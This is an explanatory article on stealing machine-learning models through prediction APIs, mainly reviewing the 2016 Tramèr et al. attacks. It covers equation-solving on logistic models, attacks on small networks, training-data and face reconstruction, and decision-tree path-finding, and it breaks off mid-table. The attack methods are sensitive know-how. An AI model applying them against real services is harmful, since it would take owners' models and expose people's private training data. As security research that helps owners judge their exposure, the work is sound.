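# Stealing model parameters through a prediction API, and whether hiding confidence values prevents it

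## What a prediction service reveals and what an attacker wants from it

A prediction service lets customers send data to a machine-learning model over the internet and receive an answer, while the model stays with its owner. A lender, for example, might send a loan application and get back "good risk" or "bad risk". The owner has usually paid for the training data and the training, and often charges by the query, so the business depends on keeping the model secret. Model extraction is the attempt to rebuild the model, or something close to it, from the answers alone.

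In *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs*, Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016) showed that several common kinds of model could be extracted with few queries and little computing. They ran their attacks against the live services of Amazon and BigML, using only models trained in their own accounts, and told the affected companies in February 2016. Most of the attacks used the confidence values returned with each answer. The paper also found that withholding these values, the natural remedy, makes extraction take more queries, sometimes a hundred times as many, but does not prevent it.

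### The model and its answers

A model is a function $f$ whose input is a list of $d$ features, $x = (x_1, \dots, x_d)$, some numeric (age, income) and some categorical (country, occupation). A classifier assigns each input to one of $K$ classes, and that class is the label. A query is one input sent to the service.

The model class is the family the function belongs to, such as logistic regression, decision trees, or neural networks of a given shape. The parameters are the numbers set by training, and together with the model class they determine every prediction. Hyperparameters are settings chosen before training, such as how heavily to penalise large weights. They often come from a short list of standard values, which makes them much easier to guess than parameters.

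Logistic regression with two classes is the simplest case. The model multiplies each feature by a weight, adds the results and an offset $\beta$, and squashes the total into a probability:

$$f(x) = \sigma(w \cdot x + \beta), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}.$$

The $d$ weights and the offset are the parameters. The total $w \cdot x + \beta$ is the raw score, or logit. The probability $f(x)$ is the confidence value, and the label is "yes" when this value exceeds one half. With more than two classes, the model computes a raw score $z_i$ for each class and converts the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$. Neural-network classifiers usually end in the same step. A decision tree uses a series of tests to sort the input into a leaf that stores a label and a confidence value, without computing raw scores of this kind.

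Prediction services can return different amounts of a model's output. *Extraction meets Distillation* (Biswas, Ojha and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes five types of interface by what they return: the label alone; the label with its probability; the top few probabilities, as in some language-model interfaces; the full list of probabilities; and the raw scores.

The last two are closer than they look. Taking logarithms of the softmax formula gives

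$$\ln p_i = z_i - \ln \sum_j e^{z_j}.$$

The final term is the same for every class, so subtracting one of these equations from another cancels it: $\ln p_i - \ln p_j = z_i - z_j$. An attacker who sees all the probabilities can therefore compute every difference between raw scores, and the only unknown is a constant added to all of them. For example, probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 could come from raw scores of about 1.95, 0.69 and 0, or from 11.95, 10.69 and 10, but only from scores that differ from these by the same amount for every class. The constant can vary between inputs, but it never affects a prediction. Withholding raw scores therefore hides very little if the owner publishes all the probabilities to many digits. Two-class logistic regression has only one raw score and no unknown constant, since $w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\big(p/(1-p)\big)$.

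More restricted outputs do lose information. The top few probabilities give only the gaps among the listed classes. A label with its own probability is as good as the full list when there are two classes, because the other probability is whatever remains, but with ten classes it supplies one number where the full list supplies nine independent ones. With $K$ classes, a bare label carries at most $\log_2 K$ bits, which is about 3.3 bits for ten classes, whereas a single probability printed to five decimal places can carry almost 17. Biswas and colleagues caution that $\log_2 K$ limits how much information one response contains but does not set a minimum for what parameter recovery requires.

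### What the 2016 attacks assumed

Three conditions made the original attacks efficient. First, the attacker knew the model class, and therefore the formula that produced the answers, so only the parameters were unknown. Second, the service returned confidence values, which turned each answer into a numerical equation in those parameters or, for a decision tree, into a rough identifier for the leaf that the input reached. Third, the attacker could send any input, including a partial one with some features left blank, and so could choose queries whose answers isolated one unknown from the rest.

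Learning theorists had long studied learners that can ask for the label of any input. Tramèr and colleagues saw two features of commercial services as new: they return confidence values and accept partial inputs, both of which help the attacker.

An attacker can't always choose the model's input directly. In a direct query, the client prepares the features on its own machine and supplies the feature vector $x$ itself. In an indirect query, the client supplies a raw item $M$, such as the text of an email, and the service turns it into features with a processing step, $\mathrm{ex}$, and returns $f(\mathrm{ex}(M))$. The step might count the words in the text, sort a number into one of several bins, or replace a country with a row of zeros with a single one in it. An attacker who doesn't know the step doesn't know which $x$ to write into the equation. Even an attacker who does know it may be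 unable to reach some feature vectors, because no country produces a row with two ones.

### What counts as a copy

"Stealing the model" covers several different results, and an owner's exposure depends a good deal on which is meant.

The most literal goal is to recover the exact parameters. Jagielski, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks*, point out that no number of queries can achieve this for ReLU networks (neural networks whose hidden units output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise). Doubling the weights and offset coming into one hidden unit and halving the weights going out of it leaves every output of the network the same, as does reordering the units. If the service returns only labels, still more parameter settings become indistinguishable, even in simple models.

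An attacker can at best use queries to recover a functionally equivalent model, meaning one that gives the same output as the original on every possible input. Even if its weights differ from the originals, the attacker can inspect them or use them to plan further attacks in much the same way.

A weaker aim is a copy that mostly agrees with the original on some population of inputs. Researchers call this agreement fidelity and distinguish it from task accuracy, which measures how well the copy does the job. A copy that corrects some of the original's errors gains accuracy but loses fidelity. An attacker who knows how the original was trained may still fail to match it. *Beyond Slow Signs in High-fidelity Model Extraction* (2024) cites a study in which the adversary had all the training data and the hyperparameters, but the best replica reached a fidelity of only 93.4%.

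Agreement is a share of inputs, so it needs a set of inputs $S$ to be a share of:

$$\text{agreement} = 1 - \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{x \in S} \mathbb{1}\big[f(x) \neq \hat f(x)\big],$$

where $\hat f$ is the copy, the comparison is between predicted labels, and the indicator $\mathbb{1}$ is 1 when they differ. Tramèr and colleagues used two choices of $S$. One was a test set of real records kept back from training. The other was a sample drawn uniformly from the whole feature space, for which 10,000 draws gave them stable estimates. For confidence values they used total variation distance, $\frac{1}{2}\sum_i |p_i - \hat p_i|$, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical and 1 when they have nothing in common.

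A good result on one of these measures does not guarantee a good result on another. The clearest example is a decision tree for detecting spam email. One version of the attack produced a copy that agreed with the tree on 100.00% of uniform inputs but only 87.20% of the test set. Uniform inputs are random combinations of feature values that wouldn't occur in a real email. Presumably nearly all of them land in a few large leaves that the attack had found, while real messages also land in small leaves that it had missed.

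A copy can also match the original more often on test inputs than on uniform ones. One copy of a small neural network, made with half as many queries as the network had parameters, agreed with it on 98.17% of test inputs and 94.32% of uniform ones. Slightly wrong copies make their mistakes near the boundaries between classes, and real data may lie far from those boundaries. Tramèr and colleagues gave this explanation for a similar pattern in another set of experiments.

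A copy that agrees with the original on labels may still differ from it on probabilities, and vice versa. If a two-class model gives one class a probability of 0.51 and the copy gives it 0.99, the labels match but the total variation distance is 0.48. If the probabilities are 0.501 and 0.499, the labels differ but the distance is only 0.002. In one experiment, researchers copied the same five-class model twice, using a different type of model each time. The copies matched its labels on 100% and 99.5% of tested inputs, but their distances from its probabilities were below $10^{-7}$ and about $10^{-2}$.

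Testing a copy on a sample of inputs cannot prove that it matches the original on every input. Jagielski and colleagues describe small networks that output zero except on a tiny fraction of the input space. With 8-bit features, a network six units wide can output zero on all but one in every 65,536 inputs. Ten thousand inputs drawn uniformly at random would have at most about a 14% chance of including any of the exceptions, so a "copy" that always returned zero would usually get a perfect score. These networks are designed to be difficult cases, and a trained model is unlikely to be that extreme, but a sample can miss any rare behaviour.

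High agreement is also weak evidence that the parameters were recovered correctly. Biswas and colleagues rebuilt networks using privileged access to their internals. When they withheld the original weights from one stage of the search, that stage assigned the wrong sign to more of the recovered weight vectors, but the finished copies still showed high agreement.

### Why anyone would bother

Tramèr and colleagues named three motives, and each calls for a different sort of copy.

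An attacker's first possible motive is to avoid prediction fees. In 2016 Google set a minimum price of \$0.50 per 1,000 predictions, and the minimum on BigML was \$0.10 to \$5, depending on the subscription. A customer who expects to need more predictions than extraction requires saves money by extracting the model first. Both the model's owner and the platform can lose money. If the platform recovers training costs through later prediction fees, a user can have it train a large model, extract that model and then stop buying predictions. This attacker needs a copy that agrees with the original on realistic inputs, though one that is accurate at the task may do just as well.

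Someone trying to get past a spam filter, malware scanner or fraud detector wants to know where the boundary lies between what it blocks and what it allows, and a much less accurate copy is enough for that. The 2016 paper discusses work by Papernot and others that aimed for only about 80% agreement with the original on test data. Inputs designed to fool that copy still fooled the original with high probability, so an attack that reaches only 80% agreement can still succeed.

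The remaining motive is to learn about the training data. Some techniques for reconstructing training records, or for testing whether a given person's record was among them, work better with a copy of the model than with query access alone. Jagielski and colleagues note that the membership test benefits from a copy that closely reproduces the original's confidence values, so total variation distance is the relevant measure. Some model classes store training points among their parameters, so extracting these models leaks training data directly.

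### What services returned in 2016, and what they document now

Tramèr and colleagues surveyed five platforms. PredictionIO was an open-source framework; the others were cloud services. The table gives what they found. (A support vector machine is a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin between two classes.)

| Platform, 2016 | Confidence values | Users could download the model | Owners could charge others | Model classes |
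|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Yes, to 16 significant digits | No | No | Logistic regression |
| Google | Yes | No | Yes | Undisclosed; the survey projected all the main classes |
| Microsoft | Yes | No | No | Logistic regression, support vector machines, neural networks, decision trees |
| BigML | Yes, to 5 decimal places | Yes, unless the owner kept it closed | Yes | Logistic regression, decision trees |
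| PredictionIO | No | Yes | No | Logistic regression, support vector machines, decision trees |

The four services that returned confidence values also answered queries with partial inputs, though support for these varied. Microsoft, BigML and PredictionIO let the user choose the model class. Amazon and Google chose it themselves, and Google did not specify its training algorithm.

Comparable services for tabular data now differ more from one another. Amazon's SageMaker Autopilot, which builds models automatically, returns only the predicted label for classifiers by default, according to AWS's *Configure inference output in generated containers*. The owner can change a setting to add the label's probability or the full list of probabilities. In one of Autopilot's training modes, a separate step processes the features before they reach the model, so clients query the model only indirectly.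 But Amazon's linear learner, whose name reveals the model class, returns a score with each predicted label, and when there are several classes it returns a score for each class, according to AWS's *Linear learner response formats*.

Google's Vertex AI returns a score for every class. The sample response in Google Cloud's *Get online inferences and explanations* contains a score of 0.96771615743637085. Probably not all 17 decimals are meaningful, because the sample's two scores add up to about 0.99999994, which suggests arithmetic accurate to roughly seven digits, though that is still a lot of precision. Google is stricter about partial inputs, requiring the client to supply a value for every feature used in training.

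BigML's decision trees remain closest to the 2016 conditions. For a single prediction, BigML shows the probability or confidence of every class, and the client may leave fields blank. Under one of its two strategies for missing values, a tree that reaches a test on a blank field stops and returns the prediction and confidence stored at the parent node. The client can therefore see outputs from interior nodes as well as leaves. Batch predictions omit confidence values unless the user asks for them. For logistic regression, BigML still returns the probability of the predicted class, but a client can leave out numeric fields only if the owner trained the model to accept missing numbers.

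## Logistic models and small networks when confidence values are returned

When a service returns confidence values, copying a logistic regression is a matter of solving simultaneous equations, and Tramèr and colleagues call the attack equation-solving. Inverting the sigmoid turns the confidence value $p$ for an input $x$ back into a raw score:

$$w \cdot x + \beta = \ln\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

The attacker chose $x$ and can compute the right-hand side, so the only unknowns in this linear equation are the $d$ weights and the offset. Each query gives one such equation, and $d+1$ of them are enough to solve for the $d+1$ unknowns, provided that none follows from the others.

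For example, a logistic regression on two features might have weights 2 and −1 and an offset of 0.5. An attacker who knows only the model type and the number of features sends it three inputs.

| Query | Confidence value | $\ln(p/(1-p))$ | Equation |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0.622 | 0.5 | $\beta = 0.5$ |
| (1, 0) | 0.924 | 2.5 | $w_1 + \beta = 2.5$ |
| (0, 1) | 0.378 | −0.5 | $w_2 + \beta = -0.5$ |

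The first row gives the offset. Subtracting it from the other two gives weights of 2 and −1, and the attacker has the whole model. (The third column uses the unrounded confidence values. Working from the three decimals shown, the attacker would get −0.996 for the second weight.)

Three queries recover all the parameters if and only if the query vectors, each with a 1 appended for the offset, are linearly independent. If the third query had been (2, 0), the service would have returned a confidence value matching a raw score of 4.5, which the attacker could already have predicted from the first two rows, and $w_2$ would still be unknown. Random numeric inputs almost always satisfy the condition, so the attacker needs no feedback between queries and can send them all in one batch.

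Tramèr and colleagues tried this on six two-class data sets, some synthetic and some public, as stand-ins for private data. The smallest had two features and the largest had 112, counting each value of a categorical feature separately. They scaled numeric features to between −1 and 1, trained on a random 70% of the records and kept the rest for testing. The attack took 41 queries on average and 113 at most. Every copy agreed with its original on all the inputs tested, both real records and uniformly random inputs, and the total variation distances were below $10^{-9}$.

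The query counts can be calculated in advance from $d+1$: 113 is 112 plus one, and 41 is the average over the six data sets. The experiment shows that ordinary software computes confidence values precisely enough for the algebra to work. The owner of a logistic regression can therefore work out how many queries an attacker would need, without running an attack, by expanding the categorical features, counting the columns and adding one. The size of the training set doesn't matter. If a lender fitted 112 weights to ten million loans, an attacker could still recover the model from 113 answers, for about six cents at Google's minimum price in 2016.

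*A Systematic Survey of Model Extraction Attacks and Defenses* (2025) still rates equation-solving as precise and efficient against simple models such as logistic regression. It also describes a follow-up by Wang and Gong, who recovered the regularisation coefficient, which sets how heavily training penalises large weights. Training settles on parameters where the effects of the data and the penalty cancel out, so someone who knows both the parameters and the training data can solve for the coefficient. This threat is narrower because extraction supplies only the parameters, and the attacker must already have the training data.

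### Taking away one condition at a time

Taking the logarithm is justified only because the attacker knows the model class. Suppose the service in the example ran a small neural network instead. The attacker could still compute $\ln(p/(1-p))$, but it would no longer equal $w \cdot x + \beta$ for any fixed weights. Solving the three equations would give a logistic regression that matched the service on three inputs and perhaps nowhere else. The attacker could not detect the error from those three answers, because three free parameters can fit any three independent equations, but could usually detect it with a fourth query. The recovered model predicts a raw score of 1.5 at (1, 1), and so a confidence value of 0.818. If the service returns a clearly different value, the assumed formula is wrong.

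Restricting the inputs can make the equations dependent. If the service encodes the applicant's country as a row of zeros with a single one, the entries always add up to 1. Adding 5 to every country's weight and subtracting 5 from the offset therefore changes no answer, so an attacker can't use valid queries to determine which version the service holds. This matters little to the attacker, because the two versions agree on every valid input, and the attack needs one fewer query for each feature encoded this way.

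Tighter restrictions make the attack harder. If an attacker can send only genuine records, and two features nearly always rise and fall together in those records, the equations are nearly dependent, and small errors in the confidence values become large errors in the estimated weight of each feature. If the service hides how it processes features, the attacker doesn't know the left-hand side of the equations, though Tramèr and colleagues overcame this on Amazon's service with the help of partial inputs.

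Without confidence values, the attacker has no equations to solve. The three queries in the example would return "yes", "yes" and "no", which establishes only that $\beta$ and $w_1 + \beta$ are positive and $w_2 + \beta$ is not. Infinitely many models meet these conditions. More labels would narrow the range but would never fix the scale, because weights of 4 and −2 with an offset of 1 give the same label as the original on every input. *End-to-End Hard-Label Cryptanalytic Model Extraction Using Efficient Sign Recovery* (2026) states more generally that, for models with a raw score per class, multiplying all the scores by the same positive number, or adding the same weighted sum of the features to each, leaves every label unchanged. The attacker can still look for the boundary between the classes, but needs a different and more demanding method.

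### More than two classes

With $c$ classes, a logistic model has a weight vector and an offset for each class, making $c(d+1)$ parameters. It computes a raw score $z_i = w_i \cdot x + \beta_i$ for each class and turns the scores into probabilities in one of two ways. Softmax regression trains all the weight vectors together and applies the softmax function. One-vs-rest regression trains a separate two-class model for each class, then rescales their outputs so that they add up to 1:

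$$p_i = \frac{\sigma(z_i)}{\sum_j \sigma(z_j)}.$$

Each answer now supplies $c$ equations, but each equation divides an exponential by a sum of exponentials over all classes, so it contains every class's parameters. The system is non-linear, so Tramèr and colleagues solved it numerically. The attacker starts from guessed parameters and uses a loss function to measure how far the guessed model's probabilities are from the service's on the queried inputs. An optimiser then adjusts the parameters step by step to reduce the loss. Ordinary training works in much the same way, except that it uses true labels instead of the service's probabilities, so existing training software needs little change.

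The shape of the loss determines whether the search ends in the right place. If the loss is convex (bowl-shaped), any point from which no small step leads downhill is the lowest point overall. The usual loss for softmax regression is convex, and a small penalty on large weights gives it exactly one lowest point. Without the penalty, many sets of weights would share the lowest loss, because adding the same vector to every $w_i$ leaves the probabilities unchanged.

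The 2016 paper claims that the loss is convex for both kinds of model, which looks too broad. In the one-vs-rest formula, the loss includes the logarithm of a sum of sigmoids, which has the wrong curvature in places, so the loss may not be convex. The solver still succeeded in practice.

The main test used the Adult data set, drawn from census records, with a person's recorded race as the label. It had five classes and 105 features, so each model had 530 parameters. With 265 queries, the softmax copy agreed with the original on 99.96% of test inputs and 99.75% of uniformly sampled inputs, and the one-vs-rest copy agreed on 99.98% of both. With 530 queries, both copies agreed on every input tested, and the computing took about three seconds on a laptop. One query per parameter also gave perfect agreement on the other multiclass data sets. These extractions took 260 queries on average and at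 most 650, for a ten-class model of handwritten digits, and gave total variation distances below $10^{-7}$.

For softmax models, one query per parameter is more than necessary. Since log-probabilities differ by exactly as much as raw scores do, any two classes give the equation

$$\ln p_i - \ln p_j = (w_i - w_j) \cdot x + (\beta_i - \beta_j),$$

which is linear again. So $d+1$ independent queries determine every difference between weight vectors, and those differences determine every prediction. That comes to 106 queries for the census model and 65 for the digits model, if the service returns all the probabilities at high precision. Tramèr and colleagues did not use this shortcut. Their 265 answers already contained enough information to settle the softmax model completely, so the copy's remaining errors presumably came from the numerical solver. An owner estimating the exposure of a softmax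 model should count $d+1$ queries, not $c(d+1)$. The shortcut doesn't carry over to one-vs-rest models, because the logarithm of a sigmoid is not linear in the raw score.

### One hidden layer

A network with one hidden layer computes $h$ intermediate values $g(u_k \cdot x + b_k)$, where $g$ is a fixed non-linear function such as tanh, and then applies softmax regression to them. Tramèr and colleagues used 20 hidden units. On the census data, their network had 2,225 parameters, with 2,120 leading into the hidden layer and 105 leading out of it.

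The attack is the same as before, but it loses its guarantee because the loss is not convex. Swapping two hidden units, along with all their weights, leaves the network's outputs unchanged, so many different parameter settings are correct. If the loss were convex, the midpoint between two correct settings would also be correct. But at the midpoint between a network and its swapped copy, the two units have identical weights, so the network effectively has one fewer unit and generally can't match the original.

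If several solutions are equivalent, any of them will do. But the search can get stuck at a local minimum, a point where every small step makes the fit worse although a better fit exists elsewhere. The resulting copy then doesn't match the original model.

More queries do not necessarily help. *Guaranteed Recovery of One-Hidden-Layer Neural Networks via Cross Entropy* (2018) notes that bad local minima can exist even with unlimited data. *Sharp description of local minima in the loss landscape* (2026) classifies the minima that arise when one two-layer network learns to imitate another. It groups them by how many of the copy's units end up pointing in the opposite direction to the original's. Flat regions can also stall a search. *Beyond Overparameterization* (2026) constructs one small polynomial network with a bad local minimum and another with a point that isn't a minimum, but where the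 loss falls so gradually at first that the decrease appears only in the fourth-order terms. Biswas and colleagues write that numerical outputs add constraints but do not make exact recovery of a deep network an ordinary linear regression problem.

In the 2016 experiments the optimiser nevertheless came close. These are the results for the 2,225-parameter network:

| Queries | Queries per parameter | Agreement on test inputs | Agreement on uniform inputs |
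|---|---|---|---|
| 1,112 | 0.5 | 98.17% | 94.32% |
| 2,225 | 1 | 98.68% | 97.23% |
| 4,450 | 2 | 99.89% | 99.82% |
| 11,125 | 5 | 99.96% | 99.99% |

Each run took between 1.5 and 3.5 minutes on a laptop without a graphics processor. Five probabilities that add up to 1 give four independent equations, so even the smallest budget supplied about twice as many equations as unknowns. The copy still got almost 6% of uniform inputs wrong. A non-linear system can have more than one solution even with enough equations, and the optimiser may also have stopped early or in a local minimum. The experiment doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

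Across all the multiclass data sets, about five queries per parameter (5,410 on average) gave more than 99.9% agreement, and about fifty per parameter (54,100 on average) gave 100% on the inputs tested. Owners of similarly small networks can use these ratios as a rule of thumb. But none of these networks had more than 2,225 parameters, so applying the ratios to a network a thousand times larger would be a guess.

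These rates measure only how often the copy agrees with the original. In *Expand-and-Cluster*, Martinelli, Şimşek and colleagues (2023) note that the 2016 paper did not claim to recover its networks' parameters. In their experiments, copies of the same width as the original got stuck in local minima with high loss, while copies four times as wide reliably reached a loss near zero. The extra units make a low-loss copy easier to find, but they also make the original's weights harder to identify among redundant ones.

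Their method therefore trains several wide copies and keeps only the hidden units that recur across them. These units have the original's incoming weights, but their order is arbitrary and their signs or scales may differ. The recovered layers had less than 10% more units than the originals. Martinelli and colleagues nevertheless considered the networks reconstructed so far too small for this to be a practical security concern.

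Under stronger assumptions, *Recovery Guarantees for One-hidden-layer Neural Networks* (2017) proves that a number of samples growing roughly in proportion to $d$ is enough to recover the network. The inputs must follow a Gaussian distribution, and the hidden units' weight vectors must be linearly independent. The method first computes a starting point close to the true weights, from which gradient descent provably converges if the activation function is smooth. An attacker who can send any input can meet the Gaussian assumption by drawing queries from that distribution, even though real data rarely look Gaussian.

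### Recovering training data

Kernel logistic regression is one of the model classes that store training records among their parameters. It replaces the raw score $w_i \cdot x + \beta_i$ with

$$\sum_{r=1}^{s} \alpha_{i,r}\, K(x, x_r) + \beta_i.$$

The kernel $K$ measures how similar two inputs are. A common choice is the RBF kernel, $e^{-\gamma \lVert x - x' \rVert^2}$, which is 1 for identical inputs and falls towards 0 as they move apart. The points $x_1, \dots, x_s$, known as representers, are actual training records. An attacker who solves for all the unknowns must also solve for these records.

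Tramèr and colleagues built such a model on images of handwritten digits, with 20 training images as representers. The 1,490 unknowns were the 64 pixels of each image, 200 weights and 10 offsets. They assumed that the attacker knew the number of representers, and they started from random noise. They solved 50,000 equations, which required 5,000 queries at ten equations per answer. As evidence of success, the paper shows five of the training images beside the closest recovered ones, but it gives no success rate.

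A second model used all 1,257 training images as representers, but the attacker looked for only ten. The recovered images resembled the average training image of each class rather than any single one. No provider in the 2016 survey offered kernel logistic regression, so the result shows a risk with this type of model but was not demonstrated on a provider's service.

*Querying Kernel Methods Suffices for Reconstructing their Training Data* (Barzilai, Margalit and colleagues, 2025) measured the leak for a related type of model, kernel models that return real-valued outputs, when the attacker knows the kernel. The researchers trained models on 500 small colour photographs from CIFAR-10 and tried to recover the photographs from queries alone. They counted a photograph as reconstructed when it and a recovered image were each other's nearest match. By that measure, they recovered 81.2% of the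 photographs with the Laplace kernel and 67.8% with the RBF kernel, but only 23.2% and 26.0% with two others. When they also required a good visual match, the first two figures fell to 77% and 62.2%.

The attacker did not need to know the number of training records. When the attacker looked for 700 images instead of 500, the share recovered with the Laplace kernel rose to 96.6%.

Barzilai and colleagues also prove that for a wide range of kernels, if the attacker looks for $n$ records and $n$ is at least the true number, more than $n(d+2)$ random queries are enough for any exact solution to contain every training record. For 500 photographs with 3,072 colour values each, that is about 1.5 million queries, though they expect far fewer to be enough when the model has several outputs. As with the network attack, the theorem describes the best possible fit and doesn't guarantee that the optimiser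 will find it.

Other models can leak information about people without storing any records. In *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures*, Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart (2015) reconstructed faces from face-recognition models, given only a person's name. Their model inversion attack starts with a blank image and repeatedly changes the pixels to raise the model's confidence that the image shows that person. The result shows what the model associates with the name and is not a copy of a particular training photograph, but it can be enough to identify someone when each class is a single person. Fredrikson and colleagues showed crowd workers a reconstruction and five photographs, and asked which one, if any, showed the same person. For the softmax model, 75% of the answers were correct, against just under 20% for random guessing.

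An attacker who has the parameters can calculate the best direction to change every pixel at once. An attacker who can only query the model must estimate it by changing the pixels slightly, one at a time, which takes about two queries per pixel. The images had 10,304 pixels, so a single estimate takes about 20,600 queries. Dionysiou, Vassiliades and Athanasopoulos (2023), in *Exploring Model Inversion Attacks in the Black-box Setting*, write that earlier query-only inversion attacks produced poor reconstructions and were inefficient in time or queries.

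Tramèr and colleagues reduced the number of queries by extracting the model first and inverting the copy on their own machine. The target was the softmax model from the earlier study, trained on photographs of 40 people, with 412,160 unknown weights. They report using 41,216 queries, against about 800,000 for inverting all 40 faces directly. The copy's total variation distance from the original was around $10^{-3}$, and the faces recovered from it looked the same as those recovered from the original. The reduction in time was smaller, since solving for the copy took 10 hours and the queries would have taken up to an hour more, while direct inversion would have taken about 16 hours.

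Both query counts are uncertain. The 2016 paper calls 41,216 the number of equations in one place and the number of queries in another, although each query to this model yields 40 equations. The comparison with 800,000 treats 41,216 as the number of queries, but if it is the number of equations, the attack needed only about 1,030 queries. The 800,000 figure assumes one estimate of the best direction per face, whereas Fredrikson and colleagues needed 5.6 steps on average for the softmax model even with exact calculations. At that rate, inverting all 40 faces directly would take about 4.6 million queries.

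By the paper's figures, extracting the model saves queries only if the attacker wants to recover three or more faces, because inverting two faces directly takes about as many queries as copying the whole model. With the logarithm shortcut, 10,305 queries would be enough to determine the model, half the paper's figure for inverting a single face directly.

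## Decision trees and hidden feature encodings: what partial inputs add

Equation-solving does not work on a decision tree because the tree's output does not follow a formula in the input. Every input that reaches a given leaf gets the same label and confidence value. On BigML, that value depends on how well the tree classified the training records that reached the leaf. If a 31-year-old and a 58-year-old applicant both get "good risk" with a confidence of 0.83127, an attacker cannot tell from that number at what age the answer would change.

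The label and confidence value together can serve as an identifier for the leaf an input reached. Answers with different confidence values must come from different leaves, and answers with the same label and the same confidence value to five decimals probably come from the same leaf. An attacker can therefore change one feature at a time, detect when the input moves to another leaf, and map the whole tree. Tramèr and colleagues call this attack path-finding.

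### Mapping a tree leaf by leaf

The 2016 paper illustrates the attack on a toy tree with two features: Size, a number from 0 to 100, and Color, which has five values (here red, blue, green, yellow and orange). The attacker begins with a random input, say a red item of size 50, and gets back the name of a leaf, leaf 2 in the paper. The attacker then looks for every condition an input must meet to reach leaf 2, and for some inputs that lead to other leaves.

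To test Size, the attacker keeps the colour red and queries sizes 0 and 100. These queries return leaves 1 and 5, so the tree must test Size on the path to leaf 2. The attacker then uses a line search to find the boundaries. Size 25 still gives leaf 1, so a boundary lies between 25 and 50. Size 37.5 also gives leaf 1, but 43.75 gives leaf 2, and further halving converges on 40. The same search above 50 finds a boundary at 60, so leaf 2 covers sizes in the interval (40, 60].

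The halving has to stop at some precision $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$, finding each boundary on this range takes at most 17 queries. If real inputs come in steps no finer than $\varepsilon$, the error left in the threshold never changes a prediction.

To test Color, the attacker keeps the size at 50 and tries the other colours. None of them reaches leaf 2. Blue and green each lead to their own leaf, and yellow and orange share one. An input therefore reaches leaf 2 only if the item is red and its size is in (40, 60].

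These tests have also produced inputs for other leaves: red items of sizes 40 and 100, and a blue, a green and a yellow item of size 50. The attacker takes each in turn, skips it if it lands in a leaf already described, and otherwise repeats the procedure from that input. When no inputs are left, the attacker has a list of leaves with their conditions, which is enough to predict the tree's output for any input.

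The list doesn't record the order of the tests. *BarkBeetle* (Wang, Sander and colleagues, 2025) points out that it also misses repeated tests of the same feature along a path, which can indicate the feature's importance. This matters to someone studying the model but not to someone who only wants its predictions.

The procedure finds every leaf as long as each leaf has a unique identifier and no interval is narrower than $\varepsilon$. Suppose it missed one. Among the leaves it found, take the one whose path from the root shares the most nodes with the missing leaf's path, and consider the node where the two paths diverge. When the attacker examined the found leaf, one of the tests varied the feature that this node splits on. That test must have reached a leaf on the other branch, whose path shares even more nodes with the missing leaf's path, which contradicts the choice of the found leaf.

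### What it costs

For a tree with $m$ leaves, the number of queries grows at most in proportion to

$$m\left(d_{\text{cat}}\,k + d_{\text{cont}}\,m\,\log_2\frac{b}{\varepsilon}\right).$$

The attacker examines each of the $m$ leaves once. At each leaf, testing one of the $d_{\text{cat}}$ categorical features takes $k$ queries, one per category. For each of the $d_{\text{cont}}$ numeric features, finding one threshold in a range of width $b$ takes $\log_2(b/\varepsilon)$ queries. The second $m$ appears because a search along one feature might cross as many as $m$ thresholds, if every node split on that feature.

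Real trees spread their splits over many features, so this bound is very pessimistic. The largest tree in the 2016 experiments had 318 leaves and 31 features. If all the features were numeric, $m^2 d$ would be about 3.1 million, even without the bound's logarithmic factor. The attack took 101,057 queries.

The number of queries per leaf is more useful to an owner. *I Know What You Trained Last Summer* (2022), a survey of model stealing, calls path-finding the least efficient of the attacks it compares, at 66 to 317 queries per parameter. Those figures match the 2016 query counts divided by the number of leaves, so "parameter" evidently means a leaf. More recently, Wang and colleagues reran the old code on five new trees and needed fewer queries, between 19 and 78 per leaf. Their Bitcoin price tree had 147 leaves and took 11,460 queries, while a tree of 155 leaves trained on similar data had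 taken 31,956 in 2016. The shape of a tree evidently matters as much as its size, and an estimate from the leaf count could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

### When two leaves share a name

Leaves can end up with the same name when they hold few training records, because two or three records can produce only a few combinations of label and confidence value. The clearest case is a tree that predicts how people like their steak. It has 193 leaves for 430 records, or about two records per leaf, and only 28 distinct names. The 318-leaf tree, which predicts a US state from tax data, has about 600 records per leaf, and every leaf has a unique name.

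If the two ends of a line search reach different leaves with the same name, the attacker concludes that nothing changes in between and misses the split. This does little harm if the split separates only those two leaves, since they give the same answer. But a split near the top of the tree may have dozens of other leaves behind it, and the attacker won't find them unless another test happens to cross into that branch.

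On the steak tree, the attack stopped after 3,652 queries, having visited only a fraction of the leaves. The copy matched the original on 92.45% of test inputs and 86.40% of uniformly random inputs.

An attacker can partly work around leaves that share a name by checking whether an input satisfies the conditions already recorded for that name. If it doesn't, it must have reached a different leaf. This check identifies a duplicate when an input reaches it, but it doesn't recover a split that the line search has already missed.

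### Starting from the root with blank fields

Partial inputs let the attacker work down from the top of the tree instead. When a blank field stops an input partway down a BigML tree, the attacker can use the answer to identify the interior node where it stopped.

An input with every field blank stops at the root, so the API returns the root's name. The attacker then fills in one feature at a time. Suppose the toy tree tests Size at its root. Filling in only the colour changes nothing, because the input still stops at the root without a size. Filling in only the size lets the input move down, and the name changes. Only the feature on which the root splits has this effect. A line search or a round of category tests then finds the split itself, and the attacker repeats the process at each node below.

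BigML's responses made this even easier because they included a property called "fields", which listed every feature that was either in the query or on the path through the tree. If an input stopped at an interior node, the one listed feature that the attacker hadn't supplied was the feature that node tested, so the attacker no longer had to try the features one by one.

According to the 2016 description, such a stop reveals the node's feature, but the attacker still has to search for the threshold. Wang and colleagues write at one point that it directly reveals the threshold, as do Sander, Rabich and colleagues (2026) in *TrEEStealer*.

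Tramèr and colleagues compared the two methods on eight trees that users had published in BigML's gallery. They queried the trees locally and discarded anything the online service wouldn't have returned. The table lists agreement first for test inputs and then for uniform inputs. The last two trees are regression trees, which predict a number instead of a class.

| Tree | Leaves | Distinct leaf names | Queries, complete inputs | Agreement | Queries, partial inputs | Agreement |
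|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
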